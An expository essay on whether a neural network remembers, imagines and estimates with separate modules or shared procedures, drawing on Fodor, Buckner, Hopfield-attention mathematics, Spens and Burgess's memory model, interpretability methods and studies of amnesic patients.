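# Separate modules or shared procedures: explaining how one neural network performs different cognitive functions

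## Modules, procedures and the parts of a transformer

Cognitive functions are the kinds of mental work that psychologists distinguish, such as remembering, imagining and estimating. A single system can often perform several of them. A shopper who bought a kettle last week can recall that she paid $42 for it, make up a price for a kettle in a short story, and estimate what kettles cost in a town she has never visited. A language model (a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next) can do the same once a user has pasted in the receipt. All three answers are dollar amounts, but the standard for a right answer differs. The recalled price is correct if it matches the receipt. Almost nothing determines whether an invented price is correct, and an estimate is good if it is close to a real price that the speaker has no record of.

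On the modular explanation, different parts of the system carry out recalling, inventing and estimating. On the procedural explanation, the same parts carry out all three, but the system runs them differently for each. If inventing has its own parts, an engineer could in principle stop a model from making up prices without harming its recall. If the parts are shared, trying to remove invention will probably damage some of its recall too.

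The three answers need not come from three separate parts. In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) pointed out that a mind has far more capacities than mechanisms. A person can add 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 1 and 3 and so on without end, presumably using one mathematical faculty. But similar answers can also come from different machinery. Fodor imagined two machines that both follow the instruction "add m to n". One does it in a single step, perhaps by measuring voltages, while the other works through a chain of smaller computations. Their answers are the same, so telling them apart requires opening them up. Fodor was writing about whether an operation is primitive or assembled from smaller ones, but his point also applies here, because the three prices alone don't show how many parts produced them.

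### What counts as a module

Fodor used "module" in a strict sense, for systems like those that parse sentences or detect colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes the nine features he gave them. A module handles a narrow range of inputs (domain specificity) and cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind (encapsulation). The rest of the mind has access to its results but not to the intermediate steps. A module runs automatically and quickly, and its outputs are "shallow", which means roughly that they take little computation and are not very theoretical. It occupies fixed brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a characteristic schedule.

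Fodor counts a system as modular if it has most of the nine features to some interesting extent, and he gives encapsulation the most weight. The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. On Fodor's reading, the viewer's knowledge does not reach the system that processes the lines. Critics dispute how far vision is encapsulated in this way.

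Only specialisation, location and breakdown, of the features on the list, are of much use for a trained network. A language model learns its weights from text, so asking which of its parts are innate is pointless. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, also runs the same layers in the same order whatever the task, so speed and automatic operation don't help to identify modules.

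Theorists of the human mind also loosened the definition of a module, for their own reasons. Fodor held that perception and language are modular but that reasoning and the forming of beliefs are not. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wanted to extend modules to reasoning and planning, and he recognised that this would be absurd under the strict definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he kept two requirements: that damage can disable the system selectively, and that other systems cannot access its internal workings. He also allowed modules to share parts. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban loosened the definition about as much and treated functional specialisation as the central feature of a module.

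For networks the useful sense is close to that of Carruthers. A module is a set of components that serves one function and that a researcher can damage or change while largely sparing other functions. Human neurology supplies the model for this. People with prosopagnosia lose the ability to recognise faces and people with akinetopsia lose the ability to see motion, in both cases with the rest of cognition otherwise normal. (Such cases carry more weight when the reverse pattern also turns up, which makes a double dissociation.)

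Location in the brain is a weaker guide to function than these disorders might suggest. The fusiform face area, which researchers once thought processed only faces, also becomes active when people look at cars and birds. Broca's area, best known for its role in speech, is also involved in sequencing actions and imagining movements. A region can be very important to one function and still serve others, and there is no reason to expect artificial networks to separate functions more neatly.

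### Procedures, and the ground in between

A procedure is a way of running a mechanism without changing its stored weights. It depends on the input, the cue indicating what to do with that input, any settings, the order of the steps, and how a person or a later stage reads the output. To show that two functions are two procedures, we must show that the same components carry out both and that a change in one or more of these factors accounts for the difference.

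A kitchen scale can weigh a bowl of flour. It can also show how much flour someone spoons out of a full jar, if they first put the jar on the scale and press the button that resets the display to zero. Weighing and subtracting look like different functions, but the same sensor does both, so both fail if it breaks. If only the reset button breaks, the scale can still weigh the bowl but can no longer show directly how much someone took out of the jar. So even the scale is a mixed case, with a large shared core and a small specialised part.

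Fodor said that modularity comes in degrees, and he allowed for minds that are only partly modular. Networks may well be partly modular too. For remembering, imagining and estimating, the range is roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | What carries out the functions | What damage should do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Different components for each function | Impair one function and largely spare the others |
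| Shared core with specialised parts | Mostly the same components, plus a few that serve one function | Impair everything if it hits the core, one function if it hits a specialised part |
| Shared procedures | The same components, run differently | Impair all the functions, though perhaps not equally |

Damage to a shared mechanism may not affect every task equally. Recalling $42 exactly takes more precision than estimating "about forty dollars", so noise in a fully shared mechanism could ruin the recall and leave the estimate apparently unaffected. A careless experimenter would mistake this for evidence of a separate memory module. A procedural system also needs something to set the procedure. If a few components pass on the cue that the user wants an estimate, damaging them will stop the system from estimating properly, even though they do none of the estimating.

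Doubts about separate parts for memory and imagination are much older than neural networks. David Hume distinguished memory from imagination by the greater "force and vivacity" of remembered ideas, without proposing a separate mechanism for each. Fodor thought this hopeless, partly because it implies that history is always more gripping than fiction. Still, Hume's approach resembles the procedural explanation, because it replaces a mechanism with a difference in some quantity.

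### Horizontal and vertical faculties

"Separate parts for separate functions" can mean two things, depending on how one divides up the functions. The older way sorts them by kind of operation, such as memory, imagination and judgement, with a faculty for each that works on any content. Fodor called these horizontal faculties. A faculty for remembering faces but not tunes would not be horizontal, because it is limited to one kind of content. On this view, people use the same faculty of judgement to tell weight from mass as to tell torts from misdemeanours, and they have no separate faculty for judging art. Plato's picture of memory as an aviary also fits this view, since all the birds live in one cage.

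Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, divided the mind by subject matter into faculties such as music and mathematics, each with its own mechanisms in the brain. Fodor called such faculties vertical. Gall described memory and imagination as "different modes of action" of each fundamental capacity, rather than as faculties themselves. On this view, a musician has musical memory and musical imagination because the brain's organ for music can work in several ways. In present terms, Gall was a modular theorist about subject matter and something like a procedural theorist about operations. These two positions are compatible, although Gall was wrong that the shape of the skull reveals a person's faculties.

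A mind can have both kinds of division. *Whirring Away*, a London Review of Books review of Fodor's book, gives the example of tap-dancing and mental arithmetic. They are different skills, since some people excel at one and struggle with the other, but both may rely on the same short-term memory, which holds the beat of the bar during dancing and the numbers to multiply during arithmetic.

A grid of tasks makes the two divisions easier to see.

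| | Prices | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | What the kettle cost | How a familiar song goes |
| Imagining | A price for a kettle in a story | A new tune |
| Estimating | What kettles cost in an unfamiliar town | How long an unfamiliar song lasts |

Losing a vertical module for music would impair every operation on music, while losing a horizontal module for remembering would impair memory for every subject. Evidence for vertical modules is therefore not evidence for horizontal ones. Suppose that damage to part of a language model wrecks its grammar but spares its arithmetic. That would be evidence about how the model divides up subject matter, but it would not show whether recalling a price and estimating one use different components. To test that, an experimenter has to keep the subject matter the same and vary the operation. Comparing the recall of prices with the imagining of tunes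 changes both, so any difference could come from either.

Fodor describes his modules as a species of vertical faculty, so a part that only remembered, whatever the content, would not count as a module for him, though it does under the looser definition for networks. The question about recalled, invented and estimated prices is therefore about horizontal modules, which Fodor's theory of modules does not cover.

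Uneven performance proves little about whether a system has separate modules. Gall argued that if there were one faculty of memory, a person who remembered one sort of thing well would remember everything well. Fodor replied that a single faculty can be strong in one use and weak in another. Top chess players remember the positions of chess pieces unusually well because they understand the game, not because they have a special memory for chess. Their advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in ways that make no sense. Likewise, a language model that recalls the prices of famous products but garbles those of obscure ones need not have two memories.

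### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts it to predict the next token. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed, while its activations are numbers it computes afresh for each input. In a procedural explanation of recalling and estimating, the network relies mainly on the same weights for both, and the two differ because of the input and the activations.

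At every token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, one layer's update at one position looks like this, following *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024):

new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The attention heads carry information from one position to another. Where the model has to produce a price, a head can compare that position with earlier ones and bring back information from those that match best. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. Each of its many neurons adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier work that MLPs associate input with features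 and heads move information. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token. The model uses this same step whether it is recalling, inventing or estimating a price.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Every component reads from it and writes to it, so the design does not separate one function from another, and any module has to arise in training. That could happen because, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), heads work in small subspaces of the stream, meaning limited sets of directions in it, and these may not overlap. Two functions could therefore share the stream and barely affect each other.

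A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out and change, such as a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a direction in the activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses heads and single neurons as its basic units because each adds separately to the stream. These units are convenient but may not be the natural ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, that whole layers are too coarse, and that some representations may stretch across layers. The choice of unit can affect whether two functions appear to share a component. If recalling and estimating both use neuron 512 but combine it with other neurons to write along different directions, they will appear to overlap when researchers compare neurons but not when they compare directions.

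A circuit is the subset of components and connections that researchers find to produce a network's behaviour on one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes it as the path through the components that computes the behaviour. Finding a circuit for recalling prices shows which components that task uses, but not whether they form a separate module. The circuit for estimating prices might contain nearly all the same components.

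Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activity to zero, to an average, or to the value it takes on some other input. If performance on a task drops, the network was relying on that component, at least in the state the ablation created. That state may never have occurred in training, and the network may fail in it for reasons unrelated to the component's normal function.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs both, then reruns the France prompt with one component's activity copied from the Italy run, and checks whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. A shift means that the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The method does not detect what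 the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

When two prompts ask for different functions, such as recalling a price and estimating one, patching between them identifies the components whose activity differs. It misses components that both functions need and that behave the same way in both, so a researcher who relied on patching alone could find a few specialised parts and miss a large shared core. Ablating components and testing both functions can reveal that core.

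## How one mechanism could remember, imagine and estimate

The procedural explanation is worth testing only if a single mechanism can remember, imagine and estimate. A very simple mechanism can do all three with café prices, although its user still has to do some of the hard work.

### Ten visits to a café

Suppose a store holds records of ten visits to a café, each giving the day, companion, drink, table and price. Five visits cost £2, three cost £3 and two cost £5. Someone supplies a cue, a description of what to look for. The mechanism scores each visit from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the cue, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It multiplies each visit's price by its weight and returns the total.

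The step from scores to weights uses a function called softmax:

weight of a visit = exp(β × its match) / sum of exp(β × match) over all ten visits

The number β (beta) sets how much more weight good matches get than bad ones. When β is 0, every visit gets the same weight whatever the cue, and when β is large, the best match gets nearly all the weight.

To remember, the user supplies a cue that has a match of 1 with one of the £5 visits and 0 with the others. With β = 6, exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, so the matching visit gets 403/412 of the weight, or about 0.978. The other nine visits, which cost £24 in total, get about 0.0024 each. The mechanism returns 0.978 × £5 + 0.0024 × £24, or about £4.95. This is 5p too low because the cheaper visits still have a little weight. Recalling one of the £2 visits in the same way gives £2.02.

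To estimate, the user supplies a cue such as "a visit to this café", which fits all ten records equally well. Equal scores give equal weights, so the mechanism returns the plain average, £2.90. No recorded visit cost £2.90, but it is a sensible guess for a future visit. A narrower cue gives an estimate for a narrower set of visits. If the Saturday visits were the two at £5 and one of those at £3, the cue "Saturday" returns £4.32, just under their average of £4.33.

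Lowering β while keeping the cue for the £5 visit also shifts the mechanism from remembering to estimating. The answer falls to £3.72 at β = 2 and to £2.90 at β = 0.

Imagining takes several lookups. A cue made of random numbers will usually resemble one record more than the rest, so the mechanism can copy the drink from that visit. It can then use three more random cues to choose a companion, a table and a price in the same way. The result might be a mint tea with Ben at the window table for £3, although Ben never drank mint tea there. If the random cues favour no visit over another, the invented price will be about £2 half the time, about £3 three times in ten and about £5 twice in ten, whereas the estimate is always £2.90.

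| | Remembering | Estimating | Imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Fits one visit | Fits all ten visits equally | Random, and new for each detail |
| β | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Number of lookups | One | One | One for each detail |
| What the user keeps | The price | The price | A different detail from each lookup |
| Result | £4.95 | £2.90 | A visit that probably never happened |

The records, matching, softmax and weighted sum are the same in all three columns. Only the cue, the number of lookups and how the output is used differ, and these are part of the procedure.

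The example has limits. Drawing each detail separately loses the connections between details. If the £5 bills were for the two most elaborate drinks, many imagined visits will pair one of those drinks with a £2 bill. The mechanism also can't invent a drink that nobody ordered. In every column, someone outside the mechanism supplied a suitable cue.

### The same sum inside a transformer

An attention head in a transformer performs nearly the same calculation. It turns the vector at the current position into a query, which plays the part of the cue. It turns the vector at each position it can look at into a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, which it can bring back. In the café, the day, companion, drink and table served as the key and the price served as the value. The head's output is

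softmax(query · keys / √d) × values

where d is the number of entries in a query or key, and the dot is a standard way of multiplying two vectors to measure how well they match. So β is 1/√d, which the designers fix in advance. The network can still sharpen or flatten a lookup, because doubling the length of the query doubles every match score, exactly as doubling β would. The query depends on the activations, so none of this requires a change of weights.

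The formula also appears in research on memory. A Hopfield network is an associative memory, which stores patterns and returns a whole pattern when given part of it or a corrupted copy. As *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) describes it, the network repeatedly updates its state to lower a quantity called energy, and the stored patterns are the low points where the updates stop changing the state. The original version with 100 units can store only about 14 patterns, even allowing for small errors.

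Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a new energy function that works with continuous numbers and derived the update that lowers it:

new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ × old state)

Here X is a table with one stored pattern in each column, and Xᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying Xᵀ by the old state gives the match scores. The update is the same calculation as in the café example, but it returns the whole pattern rather than one detail. The number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with their length, and one update is typically enough to retrieve a pattern that is clearly different from the rest. With β set to 1/√d and learned matrices to produce the queries, keys and values, the update is exactly the attention used in a transformer.

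Where the network settles depends on how different the stored patterns are from one another. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that it can settle close to a single pattern if that pattern differs enough from the others, or near the average of a group of similar patterns. If no pattern stands out, it settles near the average of them all. In the café example, these three results would be the £4.95, the Saturday estimate and the £2.90, respectively. An attempt to remember can therefore produce an estimate even though the procedure is the same. Someone who has had two hundred nearly identical coffees and tries to recall one of them may recall only the typical coffee.

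Imagining requires random starting points and a way of combining the results, so it is not one of these resting states. However, *In Search of Dispersed Memories* does connect generating with recall. It describes generative diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, as associative memory networks in its subtitle.

The mathematics shows that one kind of mechanism can both recall and average, but not that any particular network uses the same components for both. When Ramsauer and colleagues analyzed the heads of transformer models, they found that heads in the first layers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers average over smaller groups. All of these heads use the same formula, but each has its own weights. A modular theorist could therefore accept the derivation and still hold that a language model has some heads for recalling prices and others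 for estimating them.

Attention also retrieves information only from the text that the model is processing, such as the kettle receipt that a user has pasted in. A price learned in training is spread through the weights rather than stored as an item in a list that a head can search, so the café example is a poorer guide to how the model recalls it.

### A memory store that trains a generator

The café mechanism had no record of which details go together. In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) simulated a two-network system that learns this from its own memories. They meant it as a model of the human brain.

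One is a modern Hopfield network, which represents the hippocampus, a brain structure that people need to form new memories of events. It stored 10,000 computer-drawn scenes of coloured objects in rooms after a single exposure to each. Spens and Burgess set β to 20, high enough that a cue nearly always retrieves one scene rather than a blend. In the café example, β = 20 would return £5.00 to the nearest penny. They then fed the network random noise, and each burst retrieved one of the stored scenes.

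These replayed scenes trained the other network, a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a scene into 20 numbers called latent variables, and its decoder expands them back into a scene. Training pushes the network to reproduce its input accurately and to keep the latent variables close to a standard random distribution. The second goal ensures that 20 numbers drawn at random from that distribution will usually decode into a plausible scene.

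After training, this second network can do several jobs, which differ in where processing starts and stops. To recall a scene, it encodes a damaged copy and decodes the result. To imagine one, it only decodes, starting from latent variables that belong to no stored scene, such as a point halfway between those of two real scenes. It can also answer a factual question, such as what shape the object was, if a simple classifier reads the latent variables directly, without decoding.

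Recall from the generative network drifts towards what is typical. When Spens and Burgess had it recall handwritten digits, the recalled 3s were more alike than the originals. Scenes shown from an unusually close or distant viewpoint shifted towards the usual view, and people's memories show a similar shift. In a version for words, the system sometimes recalled a word that was not on the list but suited its theme, which people are also well known to do. The 5p missing from the café bill is a similar pull towards the average, but with a different cause. The café lookup gives a little weight to other records, while the generative network has learned what scenes of that kind usually look like.

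The model has two networks, with different designs and ways of learning, but remembering and imagining both use the same decoder. The generative network captures what is typical of many events, and the Hopfield network supplies what is peculiar to one event, which the generative network can't yet predict. In an extended version of the model, the Hopfield network stores a compressed description of each scene plus the individual pixels that the generative network predicted wrongly, and recall pastes those pixels over the generated picture. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* applies a similar scheme to stories, with the hippocampus storing a conceptual code and the surprising details.

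Damage should produce the same division. According to Spens and Burgess, losing the Hopfield store would block new memories and erase recent ones, but the generative network could still reconstruct older events it had fully learned. Damage to the generative network would harm old memories more than recent ones. This would be a double dissociation, but between recent and old memories. Losing the decoder would remove both vivid recall and vivid imagination but leave knowledge of facts intact. Of the three arrangements set out earlier, the model is a shared core with a specialised part.

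One kind of damage could still mislead an experimenter. Recalling an old scene requires the encoder, and imagining a scene from random latent variables does not. If something destroyed only the encoder, the simulated system could no longer recall old scenes but could go on imagining new ones. It would be easy to conclude that imagination has a module of its own, when the real reason is that recall needs an extra step. (Spens and Burgess expect the encoder and decoder to overlap considerably in the brain, but they simulated them separately.)

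Spens and Burgess built the shared mechanism into their model, partly because earlier studies of people had found that damage around the hippocampus impairs imagination as well as memory. Their simulation therefore shows that such a system works and what errors it would make, but it isn't independent evidence that brains or language models are built this way.

### Buckner's case for different designs

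The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) draws nearly the opposite lesson from modern neural networks. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the opening chapter of his book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, he argues that minds start with no innate ideas but with several general-purpose faculties, including perception, memory, imagination and attention. He recommends that engineers build a separate network module for each, a design he calls a domain-general modular architecture, or DoGMA.

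Each of Buckner's modules has its own characteristic operations and shares more information internally than with the others. Unlike Fodor's modules, they accept any subject matter and are not sealed off from the rest of the system. The older term for such modules is horizontal faculties, so Buckner's proposal is about the division at issue here. He also matches faculties to network designs, pairing memory with a system called the Episodic Controller, attention with the transformer, and imagination with variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). GANs learn to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

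The most persuasive part of Buckner's case is his answer to the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, who doubted that imagination is a single faculty because it is built from components that also serve other purposes. Buckner argues that a system with only perceptual recognition and a memory store could never generate anything new, so a system that imagines must also have a part whose operation is to generate.

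The café example partly supports him, since random cues produced new combinations but no new drinks, and no indication of which combinations were likely. Spens and Burgess had to add a second network, of a different design, to get that. There is also a good engineering reason to use two networks, because a memory store should keep each event exact after one exposure, while a generator has to blend many events to learn what is typical of them, which damages the exact record.

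But the match between designs and faculties is loose. Buckner lists the variational autoencoder under imagination, but Spens and Burgess use it to recall old events. The transformer, which he lists under attention, relies on an operation that Ramsauer and colleagues derived as a memory lookup. Buckner allows in his notes that memory and imagination may be two aspects of one faculty. He also expects faculties to compete for shared resources in the brain and perhaps to have many components in common. These allowances make his position more believable, but they also make it harder to say what would count against it.

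Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, admire the book but object that Buckner never states the DoGMA precisely enough for researchers to derive testable predictions from it. This imprecision matters for memory and imagination. If one network that both recalls and invents can still count as two faculties as long as its operations differ, then the DoGMA and the procedural explanation may predict the same result in every experiment.

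Buckner says that the DoGMA is an empirical hypothesis, to be kept only while the evidence supports it. He also says computer science has discovered that network-based systems need features such as distinct memory systems and attentional control to make decisions efficiently in difficult environments. That is a reason to build separate modules, but a transformer built without them may or may not have developed them in training.

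A different criticism concerns whether generative networks imagine at all. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 142 Cameron Buckner*, Buckner recalled that Hume had despaired of explaining how the mind composes scenes it has never met, and he suggested that image generators now offer a mechanism that people can inspect. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary written for a 2024 discussion of the book, disputes this. Fodor's complaint against Hume was that imagination can't explain why the idea of a bell brings up the idea of food, because nothing in the idea of a bell records that the two went together. A GAN gets from the category "bell" to a picture of some bell, which is a different achievement. (The café store does better on this point. The records of past visits are there, and the cue acts on them.)

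*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* also argues that image systems are poor at combining ideas, which Hume thought was imagination's other function. It cites a test of CLIP, a model that links text to images and that many image generators used. CLIP matched simple descriptions such as "red cube" to pictures more than 92% of the time. For descriptions such as "cube behind cylinder", it matched about 27% of the examples it had trained on and none of the new ones. In another test, people judged whether 1,350 pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 2 fitted their prompts, and average agreement that they did was 22%. These systems date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current generators.

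Whatever the scores, a procedure that only collects details can't tell "cube behind cylinder" from "cylinder behind cube", because both contain the same details. The café procedure, for example, could put Anna, Ben and a bill into one imagined visit, but it can't represent that Anna paid for Ben rather than Ben for Anna. So random lookup can't fully explain imagination without some way to arrange the details it retrieves.

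### Choosing the procedure and labelling the result

The main difficulty for the procedural explanation is that the café example relied on a person to keep supplying cues to the store. A real system needs a selector to set the procedure, and if the selector is a separate part, the explanation seems to rely on modules after all.

Modular systems also have this problem. A mind with a memory module and an imagination module has to send each question to the right one. Buckner calls the coordination of faculties the Control Problem, and he expects it to become more pressing as engineers combine more modules in one system. So the need for a selector does not favour either explanation, though because of it, purely procedural systems with no specialised parts may be rare.

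The selector doesn't need another selector to control it, because training has already set the weights that do the selecting. In a language model, these fixed weights turn the word "estimate" in a user's request into activity that alters the queries in later layers, and those queries determine whether a lookup is narrow or broad. The selecting might happen in a few heads that do little else, or it might be spread over hundreds of components that also do other things. In the first case, the selector would meet the definition of a module, but its function would be to choose the procedure, and it would contain no prices.

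An experimenter can tell a broken selector from a missing memory by inserting a cue by hand. Suppose the part that prepares narrow cues stops working. When asked what one particular £5 visit cost, the system now answers £2.90, because it can only consult all ten records at once. Inserting the right cue brings the answer back to £4.95, which no cue could do if the record were gone.

How much of the computation the selector does also matters. The remembering example began with a cue that fitted one visit perfectly and the other nine not at all. Turning "What did I pay that time with Ben?" into such a cue may be the hardest part of remembering, and the softmax afterwards is easy. If a network has separate components that build cues for recall, and they do most of the computation, it would be misleading to call the system procedural because the last step is shared.

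The system also has to label its output, because nothing in the numbers £4.95 and £2.90 shows that the first is a memory and the second an estimate. It could use the largest weight in the lookup as a label, which was 0.978 for remembering and 0.1 for estimating. This resembles Hume's idea that memories are more vivid than imagined ideas, and it fails in a similar way. Each lookup in imagining is as sharp as the one in remembering, so the system would label an invented visit as a memory.

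A better check is to feed the result back in as a new cue. Suppose no two visits share a companion, a drink or a table, and the match score is the fraction of these three details that agree. A remembered visit matches its own record perfectly, and that record again gets a weight of 0.978. An imagined visit whose details come from three different records matches each of them on only one detail, and no record gets a weight above about 0.25. The check uses the same store and formula, with one added part that compares the top weight with a threshold.

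The check will sometimes be wrong. About a quarter of imagined visits take two of their three details from the same record and score 0.78, which a genuine memory with one wrong detail could also score. One imagined visit in a hundred takes all three details from a single record and passes the check, whatever price the system has attached to it.

Spens and Burgess suggest a comparable signal for the brain. Their generative network reproduces familiar things with little error, so a low error can indicate familiarity. They add that confident recognition requires unique details from the hippocampus. Even with such details, memory and imagination can be hard to tell apart. If you know that a friend came to your eighth birthday party and what the present was, you could generate a scene with the right details, and it would feel like remembering. Spens and Burgess leave open whether such a scene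 counts as memory or imagination.

Some systems avoid the labelling problem by doing the two activities at different times. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes the Helmholtz machine, a forerunner of the variational autoencoder. In its "wake" phase, outside data drives activity up through the layers, and the machine infers what caused the data. In its "sleep" phase, it makes up causes and sends activity down through the layers to produce examples, which it learns from. Everything produced during sleep is invented, so it needs no label. A language model has no such phases, so it may recall one price and invent another in the same sentence.

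The selector and the label checker may therefore both be small modules. The procedural explanation would still be correct about remembering, imagining and estimating, as long as the shared components perform most of the computation. For a network that handles the same subject matter in all three ways, the two explanations predict the following.

| Test | Modular explanation | Procedural explanation |
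|---|---|---|
| Shared components | The three functions use mostly different components | The three functions use mostly the same components, apart from any that select the procedure or label the result |
| Damage | Some damage impairs one function and largely spares the others, and inserting the right cue does not restore it | Damage to the shared components impairs all three, perhaps unequally. Damage to the selector can impair one, and inserting the right cue restores it |
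| Change of task | Different components take over the work | The same components keep working, but with different cues, sharper or flatter weights, or a different number of steps |

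## What studies of people show about remembering and imagining

Researchers have compared remembering and imagining by studying people with brain damage and by scanning people's brains. Both methods are less precise than experiments on neural networks. Researchers cannot choose what an injury destroys, and functional MRI (fMRI) tracks neural activity only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, in blocks of tissue that each hold many thousands of neurons. Most of this work concerns episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, so participants usually recall events such as a party or a holiday rather than facts such as a price.

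### Patients with damage to the hippocampus

In 1985 the psychologist Endel Tulving observed that KC, a patient with severe amnesia, could not imagine his own future. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (2014), a review of such evidence, also describes HM, another amnesic patient, who was asked in 1992 what he would do the next day and replied "whatever is beneficial". These cases are only suggestive, because KC's damage spread well beyond the hippocampus and nobody published a formal study of HM's ability to imagine fictitious events.

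Demis Hassabis and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2007. They asked patients with hippocampal damage to imagine scenes, such as lying on a white beach in a tropical bay, and to describe them in detail. According to *From memory to prospection*, some patients could imagine only the sky, while people in the comparison group described whole scenes. The patients mainly had trouble fitting the pieces into one space. Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire therefore proposed that memory, imagination and navigation all depend on the ability to construct a coherent scene.

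The joint loss fits the procedural explanation, but an injury could also have damaged two modules that lie close together. Patients who lose one ability and keep the other are therefore more informative. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes a patient, P01, who had dense amnesia and had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, yet imagined fictitious and future events normally.

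P01's results suggest a separate memory module, but damage to a mechanism shared by remembering and imagining could also explain them. P01 still had some recognition memory, and what remained of the hippocampus was active during scanning. Half a hippocampus might be enough to imagine a plausible beach but not to remember a particular one.

Researchers also disagree about individual patients, such as HC, who has developmental amnesia from hippocampal damage early in life. *From memory to prospection* cites a study in which she could not generate past or future events, whereas *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* concludes that she can imagine future events.

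### Constructive episodic simulation

In 2007, Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis to explain the joint loss. Suppose a woman imagines her brother dropping a birthday cake in her office lobby, and the brother, the cake and the lobby come from three different memories. According to the hypothesis, she can combine them because her brain stored each event in parts rather than as a single recording. The regions that processed the sights, sounds and feelings of an event each keep one part, and the hippocampus links the parts.

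When a person remembers an event, the hippocampus helps reactivate the linked details and put them back together. Schemas, which are general knowledge about how such events usually go, fill in the gaps. When a person imagines an event, they draw details from several events, and the hippocampus links these details in a new combination. The brain then stores the imagined event too.

Schacter and Addis also used the hypothesis to explain why memory makes so many mistakes. Because the details are stored separately, one from the wrong event can slip into a memory, but the same arrangement lets people reuse old details when they plan. (Spens and Burgess built a similar division of labour into their simulation.)

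If this is right, imagining should use the same regions as remembering, with extra activity to form the new combination. Several early scanning studies found more activity when people imagined the future than when they remembered the past. But participants might have been recalling past events instead of imagining new ones. Someone asked to imagine a future event involving a table could recall spilling coffee on one last week and move the accident to next week. The scans would then show the same regions active in both tasks because the person was remembering both times.

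Addis, Pan and colleagues (2009), in *Constructive episodic simulation of the future and the past*, designed an experiment to prevent this. Participants described 170 events from the previous five years and named a person, a place and an object from each. At least four days later, in the scanner, they recalled some of these events. On other trials, they saw a person, a place and an object from separate memories and had to imagine a new event, in the future or the past, that included all three.

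Across the 18 people whose data the researchers analysed, remembering and imagining still engaged the same core network, so recasting old events cannot be the whole reason for the overlap. But the network contained two subsystems. One was engaged more by imagining, whether the event was set in the future or in the past, and included the front of the hippocampus and part of the frontal lobe. The other was engaged more by remembering and included parts of the hippocampus and large areas of visual cortex. The network therefore appears to be a shared core with specialised parts.

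In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave patients with hippocampal damage two tasks about how things might have gone differently, neither of which relied on episodic memory. The patients performed about as well as healthy people. They could take an event apart, add elements, recombine them and change their order. So recombining elements does not seem to need an intact hippocampus. This fits Hassabis and Maguire's emphasis on scenes better than it fits a general role for the hippocampus in recombination.

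### One process with different materials

In the 2007 hypothesis, imagination relies on the episodic memory system. By 2018 Addis had come to think this gave memory too much priority. She argued that remembering and imagining are two uses of a single process, which activates details, integrates them and stores the result. She extended the claim to perceiving events as they happen.

On this view, remembering and imagining use the same process on different materials. The details of a remembered event have occurred together before, so the event comes to mind faster and more easily. The details of an imagined event have not, which is why recombining them had seemed to require a special process. An imagined event also usually contains less sensory detail and depends more on schemas.

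Part of her evidence comes from ageing. Older adults gave fewer details specific to the event than younger adults did when describing past and future events, and the difference was about as large for the future as for the past. People who gave many of these details about past events also tended to give many about future ones. A shared process would produce these results, but a general decline in storytelling could too.

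Addis also argues that different brain activity need not mean different processes. She and her colleagues found no region that was more active in remembering when participants rated their remembered and imagined events as equally detailed. When participants rated the remembered events as more detailed, visual areas at the back of the brain were more active in remembering, but the added detail could explain that difference.

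This defence is reasonable, but it also protects the theory from most scanning results. If researchers can attribute any difference to content, a scan can count against the theory only when the contents match closely, and researchers can judge that only from participants' ratings.

Brain damage provides a harder test of Addis's account, and the results at first seem to count against it. Larry Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that some amnesic patients with hippocampal damage could not recall past events but could still imagine scenes and events. Addis and her colleagues found the reverse in patients with semantic dementia, who lose general knowledge. These patients could remember past events but could not imagine specific future ones. Together these results look like a double dissociation, the classic sign of separate modules, although the two halves come from different studies.

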